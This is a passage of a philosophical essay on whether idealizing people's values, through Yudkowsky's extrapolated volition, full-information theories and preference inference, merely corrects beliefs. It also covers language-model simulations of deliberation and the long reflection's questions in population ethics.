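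All of these are true of Fred, but they don't always go together. If someone gave him a drug that made him love empty boxes, he would be delighted with box A and never regret his choice, though it wouldn't be what he had wanted when he chose it. A person's later satisfaction therefore doesn't show that anyone has corrected a mistake. Giving Fred box B does correct a mistake, because he already had an aim and was wrong only about how to achieve it.

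Helping Fred doesn't require a model of him, either. Yudkowsky points out that one could open both boxes and let him look, or advise him to ask for box B.

### What else extrapolated volition changes

Yudkowsky next supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want a very powerful AI to be like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and today's Fred might not recognize the man he would become. Yudkowsky proposed that such an AI should act on what people would want under a list of conditions, only the first of which is mainly about correcting beliefs.

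That condition is that people "knew more", as Fred would if he looked in the boxes. Even here, somebody has to decide which facts to add and how to convey them. Arbital concedes that terms like "know more" seem "value-laden".

If people "thought faster", which for Yudkowsky includes thinking more intelligently, they would also find better ways to achieve their aims. His example is someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who after another week of thought would prefer a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. However, a person could spend that week thinking about whether animals matter as much as people, and come away with a different aim.

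Yudkowsky's condition that we "were more the people we wished we were" changes desires directly. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of what Fred wants. Fred has a false belief about his own motive, but he might accept the truth and still want to kill Steve. A prediction of what he would want under this condition therefore has to assume that he has less hatred as well as more knowledge.

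Yudkowsky adds that the idealized people should have "grown up farther together", because nobody develops alone. Other people would teach Fred facts, but they would also change what he enjoys, whom he cares about and what embarrasses him. Yudkowsky allows the process to leave out social influences that are not worth including, such as the most appealing trash-talk television, which requires a judgment about which influences are good for people.

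The remaining conditions concern what to do with the results, and none of them corrects a belief. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and a strong, settled wish of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one of 60 percent. People's own wishes would determine which of their desires counted and how the AI interpreted those desires.

Yudkowsky saw that the result of idealizing someone's values could end up far from that person. He used "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to them, "spread" for how unpredictable it is, and "muddle" for how far the person's wishes contradict each other. He thought that as these increase, the AI should do less, and that it should become reluctant to pursue goals sooner than to prevent losses. For example, suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our remote future selves would treasure cheesecake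 for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this might justify protecting existing cheesecakes, but not filling our lives with them.

He sets a stricter limit for people, who should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because we predict one another badly and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his disagreement is final, and we should not believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's real wishes. Modeled participation breaks this rule whenever voters would reject the estimates counted in their place.

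### Eight people who would change their minds

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described eight people whose attitudes idealization might improve.

| Person | Present attitude | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Alfred | Wants his puppy to be happy | Learning that it is a robot with no feelings |
| Betty | Feels passionately about a cause | Learning that she mostly wants to impress a friend |
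| Cindy | Tries to raise people's average well-being | Learning what that theory implies in strange cases |
| Denny | Wants a grand piano more than to give $10,000 to a malaria charity | Vividly imagining the lives the money would save |
| Ernesto | Refuses to cut off a trapped hand, though he will die if he doesn't | Thinking about it calmly |
| Francene | Prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York | Noticing that she keeps paying to go around in a circle |
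| Giovanni | Thinks he must ruin a suit to save a drowning child, may buy a suit instead of saving a distant child, and sees no moral difference | Having to give up one of the three |
| Harriet | Wants a co-worker to suffer | Her own wish not to feel this way |

Carlsmith thinks only Alfred is straightforwardly making a mistake about means. Alfred takes the robot to the park to make a conscious animal happy, but there is no such animal. Once he learns this, he can stop going to the park without changing his mind about puppies.

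Learning a missing fact would not be enough for the others. Denny already knows that his money would save several lives. Cindy would learn that her theory has strange implications, but she could accept them. Francene could make her preferences consistent by reversing any one of them, and consistency gives her no reason to choose one over another. Giovanni must also give something up. Carlsmith supposes that Giovanni would decide distance matters after all, but someone else in Giovanni's position might conclude that he can never buy another suit.

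Harriet may have no false beliefs. She has a cruel desire and a desire to be rid of it, and idealization removes the cruel one. Carlsmith asks why the second desire should take priority, since both are just desires. The priority seems obvious in her case because most of us dislike cruelty. But a soldier might pity his prisoners and wish he didn't, because he has learned to think of pity as weakness. The same rule would remove his pity. Anyone who wants to idealize Harriet's values but not the soldier's is relying on a view about which desires are good.

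An example from the philosopher Peter Railton (1986) seems closer to Alfred's. Lonnie, a traveler in a foreign country, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to drink clear fluids instead. Railton asks what the informed self would want the actual self to want, rather than what it would want for itself, because the two have different needs. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) illustrates the difference with someone who wants to see a movie. He should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of him wouldn't want to look it up because he would already know.

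If Lonnie only wants to settle his stomach, the informed version of him is right to recommend clear fluids. But Lonnie is also homesick, and milk reminds him of home. If he would gladly feel ill for an evening to taste it, telling him about dehydration corrects his belief but doesn't determine what he should drink. His adviser would also have to know how much the reminder of home matters to him.

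### Why should the improved version be right?

Railton's theory is one of several full-information accounts, according to which something is good for a person if, once fully informed, they would want it or would want their actual self to want it. Most of these accounts are subjectivist, meaning that they explain what is good for people by what people want, not the other way around.

The philosopher David Enoch thinks subjectivists have no reason to idealize people's wants. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out Enoch's argument from "Why Idealize?" (2005) before replying to it. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to put a new battery in your watch, because the time doesn't depend on the watch and a better watch is more likely to show it. But if the time were whatever your watch showed, a failing battery couldn't make the watch wrong, and you would have no reason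 to replace it. According to Enoch's argument, if wanting something is what makes it good, our wants are like that second watch, so we have no reason to improve them before consulting them.

Subjectivists could say that informed wants give more plausible answers than actual wants about what is good for people, but Enoch considers this ad hoc. To reject the answers based on actual wants, subjectivists seem to need some other idea of what is good for people, and then wants are no longer what makes things good.

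Sobel answers that people who are misinformed about an option don't, in a sense, want that option. A woman may be desperate to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that the marriage would make her miserable. She wants the marriage she imagines, and information matters because it directs her desire toward the one she would actually have.

He compares this to testing which ice cream flavor people like best. A careful tester has people clear their palates between flavors, makes sure they are equally hungry each time, and varies the order. She can do this without any opinion about which flavor they ought to prefer. The precautions do help people grasp a fact, but only the fact of what each flavor is like.

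Sobel's argument is a good answer to Enoch about information, and it supports helping people to "know more". But it doesn't support the rest of extrapolated volition. Harriet may know exactly what her co-worker's suffering would be like and want it for that reason. The argument also gives Giovanni no reason to make his principles consistent. According to Dorsey, both critics and defenders of idealization have overlooked how different its roles in a subjectivist theory can be.

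Sobel also describes a more cautious view from the philosopher Donald Hubin, in which only what people already want for its own sake counts, and they use information to find the means to it. This is enough to help Fred and Alfred, and it doesn't require an imaginary self. It is less clear what Hubin's view implies for someone who has never wanted children but would love them if she had them. Perhaps they would be a means to the love or happiness she has always wanted, or she would have acquired a new end.

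Enoch allows subjectivists one defense, which is to admit that people ordinarily think of values as independent facts and to propose idealized wants as a replacement for that way of thinking. Sobel observes that many subjectivists meant their theories this way all along. Enoch was not persuaded by the rest of Sobel's reply, as the title of his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, shows.

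### Can anyone appreciate every life?

Even if subjectivists have a reason to inform people fully, doing so may be impossible. David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how they are presented. Denny might read that his donation would save several lives, look at photographs of the children, or spend a week in their village. He might also hear a great pianist play the instrument he wants. It is unclear which of these would make him fully informed. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disease problem showed a small version of this effect, since many philosophers' answers depended on whether they read how many people would live or how many would die.

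Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that one person could appreciate all the lives open to her, because what a life is like depends partly on the character of the person living it. A woman who could be happy in a convent may be unable to see what anyone enjoys about trading bonds. If we imagine changing her until she understood both, she might be so different that it is unclear why her preferences should settle what is good for the original woman.

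Sobel had raised a similar problem in 1994. Someone who has had many kisses can't find out what one of them would have been like as a first kiss. He considered a procedure in which the idealized person lives one life after another, forgets each before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. As Muehlhauser and Williamson report, he thought that suddenly remembering a life might be nothing like living it, and might drive the person insane. He also pointed out that the idealized person's opinions would change over time, so there would be many versions to consult, and they would disagree. And a person who had experienced much better lives might see their actual life as we would see ours after a severe brain injury, and decide that their actual self would be better off dead.

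Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that these objections are mostly aimed at definitions of what is good for a person. Extrapolated volition is meant to help an AI find out what a person values, and a method can be useful for that without being perfect. They suggest simulating many versions of the person, which start from different ages and develop in different ways, and letting some of them vote and bargain like members of a parliament. Since no version has to live more than one life, none needs to forget anything. They concede that the members might still think their actual self better off dead, and that none of them could compare every possible life. They also concede that if most possible lives led to madness, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad".

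An estimate can be useful without being perfect. We often make rough guesses about what a friend would want, and the friend is often grateful. But a parliament of possible selves does more than estimate. If a young woman could become either a nun or a trader, and would be glad of whichever she became, she may have no present view to estimate. By choosing the parliament's members and voting rules, the modeler would be helping to decide who she becomes.

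These rules can matter a great deal. Arbital describes a danger in a parliament of different people who draw lots for absolute power if they fail to agree. Suppose that 99 percent of them would create a future worth 1 to everybody else, and the remaining 1 percent would create a future worth −100. For the majority, the draw has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than nothing, so they would give up almost everything to avoid it. A few vicious versions of one person could extract the same concessions from the other versions.

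### Does it depend on what value judgments are?

If value judgments are beliefs about moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, idealization may well be a kind of correction. Cindy might discover that average well-being was never the right thing to aim for. Enoch's question about the watch then has an easy answer, because there are moral facts for an improved mind to get right. But Cindy's idealized self could still be wrong about them, which limits its authority. A perfectly consistent and well-informed person who wanted others to suffer would be mistaken, and his fellow citizens would have no reason to defer to an estimate of his views. Recognizing an improved self would also be as hard as recognizing a moral expert.

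If value judgments are instead attitudes, such as desires or commitments, people can still learn from new information that they are pursuing their ends badly. But if Ruth's concern for any creature that can feel pain is basic, in Sen's sense that no fact would overturn it, information alone won't change it. Any process that removes it must change Ruth in some way other than by informing her.

Carlsmith explains why it is hard to improve people's knowledge while leaving their values alone. If a robot's programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in one part of its memory, they could give it any amount of knowledge without changing that line. People's values aren't stored separately like this. Our beliefs, desires and habits are mixed together, and the process that is supposed to reveal our values may partly create them.

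For example, suppose a novel contains nothing false but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now thinks it would corrupt her, but if she read it, she would think it had opened her eyes. She has to decide whether her idealized self should have read the book. She could use her present attitudes to decide, but those may conflict or need improving themselves. She could use her idealized attitudes, but she can't know what those are until she has decided about the book. Carlsmith compares this to holding a vote, by the best voting method, on which voting method is best. He concludes that idealized selves can advise us, but that we have to choose which of them to trust.

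LessWrong's article on extrapolated volition as a moral theory suggests a position in between, in which a person who asks what is right is asking for the result of extrapolating their own present mind. The answer is already fixed, though the person doesn't know it, so idealization would discover it. A pill that made you want to kill people would not make killing right, because "right" refers to the result for your mind as it was when you asked. The theory also uses standards the person would endorse to distinguish valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, such as a pattern of spinning spirals that hijacks the brain. If the altruist's standards rule out the novel, her conversion would be a corruption. If they don't clearly rule such books in or out, there is no fixed answer to discover.

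Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, takes the standards from social life instead. He builds on Adam Smith, who thought we learn to judge ourselves by seeing how others react to us. When we notice that some of those people are biased or don't know what happened, we begin to imagine an informed and impartial spectator. Ben-Moshe argues that idealizing people further is not ad hoc, because they already try to judge this way. A slaveholder who is scrupulously fair to other slaveholders already uses the standard of impartiality but arbitrarily limits whom it covers.

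This makes idealization a correction in many cases where someone's information is accurate but their sympathy is too narrow. But the slaveholder could reply that he values fairness among his own kind and never meant it to go further. If there are no moral facts beyond people's attitudes, it is hard to say he has misunderstood himself, although the rest of us can still condemn and stop him.

### Two people who choose the same operation

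A modeler who wants only to correct beliefs still has to know what a person believes and what they value. Behavior often reveals neither. Suppose Grace and Victor have similar knee injuries. Physiotherapy is certain to help, and both value the improvement at 1.8, on a scale where 0 means no improvement. An operation would either repair the knee completely or do nothing.

| | Grace | Victor |
|---|---|---|
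| Chance of success they believe in | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Value of a repaired knee to them | 10 | 4 |
| What the operation seems worth | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| What they choose | Operation | Operation |
| What it is worth if the true chance is 0.4 | 0.4 × 10 = 4 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |
| What they would choose if informed | Operation | Physiotherapy |

Grace cares a great deal about her knee and underestimates the surgeon, while Victor cares less and overestimates him. Learning the surgeon's true success rate would strengthen Grace's choice to have the operation and reverse Victor's, but a modeler who knew only that both wanted it couldn't tell them apart. Asking how good physiotherapy would have to be before they preferred it wouldn't help, because both would say 2. If the modeler assumed that they knew the true chance of success, 0.4, she would infer that each valued a repaired knee at 5, because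 0.4 × 5 = 2. She would then predict that both would still want the operation once informed, and would send Victor to a surgeon he would have refused if he had known the true chance.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) describes the general difficulty. If beliefs and values are both subjective, a person may rate an option highly either because they think a good result is likely or because they value that result strongly.

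Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behavior over time. By their count of the quantities involved, a problem with 10 possible situations and 3 options in each has 321 unknowns, but complete knowledge of a person's behavior would supply only 20 numbers. Researchers fill the gap with assumptions. A common one is that people's beliefs are accurate, but a modeler who wants to correct those beliefs can't use it. Another is that the researcher already knows what people want. In one study, researchers inferred what professional tennis players believed about where to serve by assuming that they wanted to win the game, but no one can assume anything so simple about what voters want.

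Even if a modeler knows what people believe, their behavior can fit more than one set of preferences. A woman might attend an evening class every week, believing that it makes a promotion 10 percentage points more likely. She might value the promotion at 100 and attending the class itself at −4, which makes the class worth 10 − 4 = 6 to her overall. Or she might not care about promotion and value attending at 6. If she learns that the class improves her chances by only 2 points, she quits in the first case, because the class is now worth 2 − 4 = −2, but keeps attending in the second. Rawat and Rust explain that preferences which fit a person's behavior equally well can predict different behavior once the consequences of the person's actions change. Correcting beliefs raises the same problem, because it changes the consequences that people expect.

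Experiments can help. An operation that Grace and Victor both knew had a 50 percent chance of success would be worth 5 to her and 2 to him. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching someone act in two sufficiently different environments can reveal their preferences almost completely, if other assumptions hold. But it would be easier for a doctor to tell Grace and Victor the true chance and ask them again.

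The problem gets worse if people also fail to act on what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that any behavior is then compatible with any values. A man who loses every game of chess may be a terrible player who wants to win or a brilliant one who wants to lose, and we can't find out which by watching more games.

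Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't settle what the man wants. The simplest explanations are that he wants to make exactly the moves he makes, or that he wants nothing and just makes them. Any account that allows him both goals and mistakes is more complicated, and the account in which he is trying to lose is about as complicated as the one in which he is trying to win. A modeler therefore has to assume something about which behavior is a mistake, and can't get this from observation alone.

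People make such assumptions all the time, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that we often agree about when someone is being irrational. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a program that allows for particular failings, such as false beliefs and giving too much weight to the near future. It infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together from how the agent moves around a simple map. A few moves often fit several explanations, but people offer much the same ones.

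Everyone agrees that the chess player is trying to win, but many political cases are harder. If a voter cares far more about his compatriots than about foreigners, that could be one of his values or a bias that keeps him from acting on his values. A modeler who removes it as a bias will describe the result as what the voter really wants, but she has to make a value judgment of her own to treat it as a bias.

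### Predicting what discussion would do

If extrapolated volition includes how people would have "grown up farther together", the model also has to predict how they would influence one another. Jang and colleagues tested six language models on a much smaller version of this task in their September 2026 simulation of the South Korean poll on two unfinished nuclear reactors. Each agent had a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The table shows how many of those who took a side favored resuming construction.

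| Stage | Real panel | Agents, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After reading the arguments | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |

The real panel ended up in favor of finishing the reactors, while the agents from all six models ended up against it. Reading the arguments moved the panel slightly toward construction and moved the agents from five of the models away from it. A forecast that the panel's first answers would stay the same would have been much more accurate than any of the models.

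The agents hardly needed one another to change their minds, though they appeared to discuss the question. When each agent spoke without seeing what the others said, the final results differed from those of the discussions by at most 9 points. Agents were less likely to change sides when an argument seemed to come from another participant than when it had no source. When they were told that they had made the argument themselves, between 81 and 93 percent changed sides.

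The real panel met for three days and questioned experts, while the agents read short summaries and spoke three times each. Five facts about a person are also very little to go on. In a related test using national surveys, two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices only 4 to 8 percent of the time, while two agents with matching backgrounds did so 46 to 47 percent of the time. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that could read people's brains, and this study can't show how well such an AI would do. But a government using modeled participation today would have records much like those Jang and colleagues used, and two citizens with matching records may want quite different things.

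## How much do the questions of a long reflection turn on facts?

A long reflection is a proposed pause before humanity takes irreversible steps. It would give people time to think about what they value, rather than relying on a model of what everyone would value after more thought. Hardly anyone has thought about the questions it would address, so nearly everyone is ignorant in some way. But a model that adds facts could help only with the questions that depend on facts.

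### What the reflection is for

Toby Ord wants the reflection to work out which kind of future would be best for humanity. *Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes a passage from *The Precipice* in which he hopes for the true answer, if moral questions have one. Failing that, he would accept whatever people would agree on after ideal reflection, or else the best compromise between them. He also includes some factual questions. Human Progress' *Heinlein's Wager Against Nihilism* quotes him as saying that people must learn which futures are feasible and how to bring them about, which takes science, engineering and economics.

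William MacAskill puts more of the factual work before the reflection. Wiblin and Harris report in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018) that he imagines perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years on the question of what is valuable. He assumes that they start with vast intelligence and an "amazing empirical understanding of the world". If so, they will already have overcome most of their factual ignorance and will spend their time on questions that the facts don't settle.

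People may have to face some of the reflection's questions while they still lack many of the facts. The EA Forum entry on the long reflection describes an objection that humanity probably can't become safe without first making large, irreversible decisions about settling space, governing the world and enhancing human minds.

The table shows what facts could contribute to four of these questions and what they would leave open. A digital mind is one that runs on a computer instead of a brain, and it has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake.

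| Question | Facts that would help | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Do digital minds have moral status? | Whether they are conscious, and what they feel | Whether anything besides feelings matters |
| How many beings should exist? | How many could exist, and how well they would live | How to weigh more lives against better ones |
| How should people share resources beyond Earth? | What is within reach, and whether anyone could enforce an agreement | Who should get a share, and how large |
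| Should one way of life or many fill the future? | Whether different societies could coexist peacefully | Whether variety is good in itself |

In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, a 2018 interview, MacAskill suggests giving each of 10 billion people an equal part of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade, though he notes that this may be hard to enforce. Counting the galaxies would not settle whether people born later should get any. In another Future of Life Institute interview, *The Precipice*, Ord imagines a digital person who splits in two so that one copy can stay on Earth while the other leaves for the stars. Even someone who knew exactly how the copying works would still have to decide whether the copies get one share or two.

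Facts matter more to some people's views about variety than to others'. According to Human Progress, MacAskill wants a "morally exploratory world", in which better norms tend to win out over time. Someone who wants variety only for this reason would stop wanting it if they learned that the most aggressive society usually wins, however bad its norms. Other people value a way of life for its own sake. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who think a great future must be recognizably human with people who think it must be radically different. They could know all the facts about our successors and still disagree about whether to welcome them.

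### Two people who want to prevent suffering

Mei and Tomas both want as little suffering as possible. A company asks for permission to run a million digital minds that would do tedious work, and plans to spend the profits on pain relief for hospital patients. If the minds are conscious, the work would cause each of them 1 unit of suffering, or a million units in total. The pain relief would prevent 50,000 units. The plan therefore reduces expected suffering only if the probability that the minds are conscious is below 5 percent. Mei thinks it is 30 percent, so she opposes the plan. Tomas thinks it is 1 percent, so he supports it.

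If scientists knew whether the minds were conscious, a modeler could add that fact, and the modeled Mei and Tomas would agree without any change in their values. Such a model is best suited to this kind of disagreement. But Ord points out that we know very little about how consciousness works, though he sees some reasons to think that computers could produce it, so the modeler has no such fact to add. If she adds the theory she finds most plausible instead, the "informed" Mei and Tomas will both reflect her guess. She is as ignorant on this question as they are, so their ignorance is no reason to replace their judgment with hers.

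Asking the digital minds might not help. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people could design such minds never to complain. People could even design them to enjoy their servitude, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think might still be bad.

Suppose Mei and Tomas learn that the minds are conscious and love their work. Nobody suffers, so the aim they share gives them no reason to object. Tomas may be satisfied, while Mei may think it degrading to create someone who is happy to be owned. More information would then have settled their disagreement about consciousness and revealed another they hadn't noticed.

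### Ten billion lives or a trillion

Ines and Karl agree on every relevant fact. They must choose between a future with 10 billion lives at a welfare level of 80 and one with 1 trillion lives at a level of 5. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| Measure | 10 billion lives at 80 | 1 trillion lives at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 800 billion | 5 trillion |
| Average welfare | 80 | 5 |
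| Total, counting each life from a threshold of 10 | 700 billion | −5 trillion |

Karl goes by the total and chooses the trillion lives, while Ines goes by the average and chooses the 10 billion. A model that only added facts would change neither choice.

The last row uses a critical-level view, which *For A Deep Reflection* describes. On this view, a life adds value to the world only by the amount its welfare exceeds some threshold, and a life below the threshold makes the world worse. The choice of threshold can decide which population is better. With a threshold of 4, the larger population is better, by 1 trillion to 760 billion, but with a threshold of 4.5 the smaller one is, by 755 billion to 500 billion. Nobody could find out by observation which threshold is right.

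Facts could still end the disagreement between Ines and Karl. If the available resources could support only 150 billion lives at a level of 5, the total would be 750 billion, and Karl would choose the 10 billion happier lives too. But he still wouldn't share Ines's values, and they would disagree again if someone discovered more resources. A modeler who noticed only that informed people all chose the smaller population could easily mistake their shared choice for agreement about what matters.

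### An argument someone has never heard

Karl has never heard of the repugnant conclusion, the philosopher Derek Parfit's name for the claim that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose members' lives are barely worth living would be better. Karl's view implies this, though he may find it appalling. At a level of 0.01, 100 trillion lives have a total welfare of 1 trillion, so by his standard they are better than 10 billion lives at 80.

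Ines has a problem too, because a series of apparent improvements leads from the future she prefers to the one Karl prefers:

1. Start with 10 billion people at 80.
2. Raise them all to 81, and add 990 billion people at 4. The original people are better off, and the new ones have lives worth living.
3. Share welfare equally and increase the total slightly, so that everyone is at 5. The average rises from 4.77 to 5.

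Ines can reject the second step because it lowers the average from 80 to 4.77. But her standard also implies that creating people with terrible lives can be an improvement. If everyone's life were at −100, adding an equal number of people at −90 would raise the average to −95.

Neither of them has a false belief about the world, and they could know what every galaxy contains without having thought of any of this. They also have values already. Karl wanted there to be more happiness and would have hated to give up a paradise for a large number of drab lives, but he hadn't noticed that these could conflict.

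A model could find the conflict by arithmetic alone, but predicting what Karl would do about it is much harder. He might accept the repugnant conclusion, adopt a threshold, care about the average as well as the total, or decide that no theory of population is right. Philosophers who know the argument well have taken each of these positions, so a modeler who picks one for Karl is not supplying knowledge he lacks.

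This is why the case for helping Karl to think is so much stronger than the case for replacing his answer with an estimate. Explaining the argument to him takes a few minutes, and he can object, ask for another example or ignore it. Anyone who wanted to count an estimate of his reaction instead would have to show that the estimate is accurate and that there is a good reason not to ask him. The usual reason is that people have no time, but in a long reflection they would have thousands of years. Downs's point about incentives would still apply, so some people might not bother to think, but society could pay them to, as courts pay jurors.

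Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, propose this kind of help for today's democracies. They want AI systems to summarize debates, translate and help people express their views, without reaching conclusions for them. They would use AI to make information easier to get, but not to shorten the thinking, because they believe people's preferences improve through the work of understanding one another. Each additional participant would cost little, so many more people could take part than in a citizens' assembly.

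Such help has limits, though. Forethought gives the example of explaining to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE why online privacy matters. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of reflection, and with a much better mind, may have no effect on them in an afternoon. If we rely on a model of the person because explanation fails, they have no way to tell whether the model is right about them. Yudkowsky himself thought an AI should do less when its conclusions would be hard to explain to the people they concern.

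### Would informed people come to agree?

In his 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, MacAskill said he hoped that, if there is a correct moral view, extremely well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would be more doubtful that one exists.

There are some reasons to expect convergence. Many moral disagreements come from factual ones, and others from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit if shown them. Advanced AI could help with both. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Moorhouse and MacAskill quote, suggests that philosophy has made slow progress because human brains are badly suited to it. People with very different outlooks also already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good.

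Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this agreement would last, because it depends on health and wealth being useful for almost any purpose. A person who values only pleasure and a person who values getting what one wants can both support building hospitals. With enough technology, the first might create beings in a uniform state of bliss who hardly want anything, and the second might see little value in them. Some present agreement may also reflect pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after the church's president reported a revelation, at a time when the US government was pressing the church to end the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

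Their simplest point is that people have hardly begun to reflect. Two people who start at the same place and walk 10 meters in any direction will still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles they may not be. This is a good reason not to infer much from today's agreement, but it doesn't show that people would drift apart as they reflected more. Two walkers heading for the same mountain will meet however far they have to go, and the two sides disagree about whether reflection has a common destination like that.

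Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if there are moral truths, they may be so strange that people would avoid learning them, or would not want to act on them once they had. If there are no moral truths, Moorhouse and MacAskill see little reason for different people to reach the same conclusions, since people would start with different intuitions and also reflect differently. For example, someone who cares a lot about having a simple theory may accept the repugnant conclusion, while someone who trusts their intuitions more may reject the theory that implies it. Even two people who decided to maximize pleasure would need to agree on which experiences are best, including many that nobody has had.

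The history of moral progress doesn't reassure them either, because we judge it by our own values, as we do Bentham's record. Not everyone would agree that values have improved. If American families had never averaged fewer than four children, the country would have more than a billion people, and someone who shared Karl's view might see the absence of those extra people as an enormous loss. Much past progress also happened because mistreated groups protested, which chickens and people who will never exist can't do.

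These arguments make full convergence look unlikely, but Moorhouse and MacAskill set a demanding standard for it. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could have, and they think small differences in values could lose most of that value. People could fall short of this standard and still agree that nobody should be tortured. Disagreement among today's ethicists is some evidence against convergence, but they have had far less time to think than a long reflection would allow.

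Ord has allowed for lasting disagreement from the start. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he said that if ethics depends on what people like, some disputes may be impossible to resolve, and the reflection should then look for the best compromise. Arden Koehler asked whether the reflection might just turn into politics. Ord agreed that there could be fights, but he wanted a conclusion that people would still accept in a thousand years, not one that reflected who had the most power when the fights ended.

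Moorhouse and MacAskill also put more hope in compromise than in convergence. One group could fill the Milky Way with the kind of society most people would like, while total utilitarians, who share Karl's view, took all the other galaxies within reach. Each group might get almost everything it wanted.

Dividing up space satisfies people who mainly want more of something for themselves or their own society, but not people who object to what their neighbors are creating. Karl would be delighted with it. But suppose Ines gets her 10 billion people at welfare level 80 in the Milky Way, and Karl puts his trillion at level 5 elsewhere. If Ines cares about the average across the whole universe, that average is about 5.7, hardly better than if Karl had taken everything. Someone with a critical level of 10 would think Karl's galaxies made the universe much worse than an empty one.

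### Whose values would the model use?

If everyone's informed and reflective values were the same, a modeler could extrapolate anyone's values and get the same result. Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what was best and doing it.

If people would not converge, the result depends largely on who is modeled. Modeling Karl would lead to a recommendation of a trillion lives at 5, and modeling Ines would not. MacAskill points out that a few hundred years ago, people who asked what "we" want would have meant what white men want. Learning more facts might have changed some of those men's conclusions, but it would not have given anyone else a say. A modeler who leaves out digital minds today might be making a similar mistake, and she can't avoid it by consulting everyone with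 moral status, because who has moral status is one of the questions.

Even if nobody is formally excluded, people who enjoy reflecting may end up with the most influence. *Reading List Preview* raises the concern that they will come to believe that anyone who still disagrees with them hasn't reflected enough, and so lose sympathy for people who disagree. That belief would be justified only if reflection leads everyone to the same conclusions.

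Other people may not want to be represented by their more reflective selves at all. Forethought imagines someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of thought, this person might no longer see any reason to favor their partner over a stranger. Most people who heard this prediction would still buy the present. A model that counted their reflective judgment instead would represent them with a view they had heard and rejected.

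Nobody can find out in advance whether people would converge, so a modeler has to consider what happens if she is wrong. If she models only a few people because she wrongly expects everyone to converge, the rest lose their say in irreversible decisions. If she includes everyone when a few would have been enough, reaching the same answer takes longer. That delay could be harmful if a decision is urgent, but people in a long reflection would have plenty of time.
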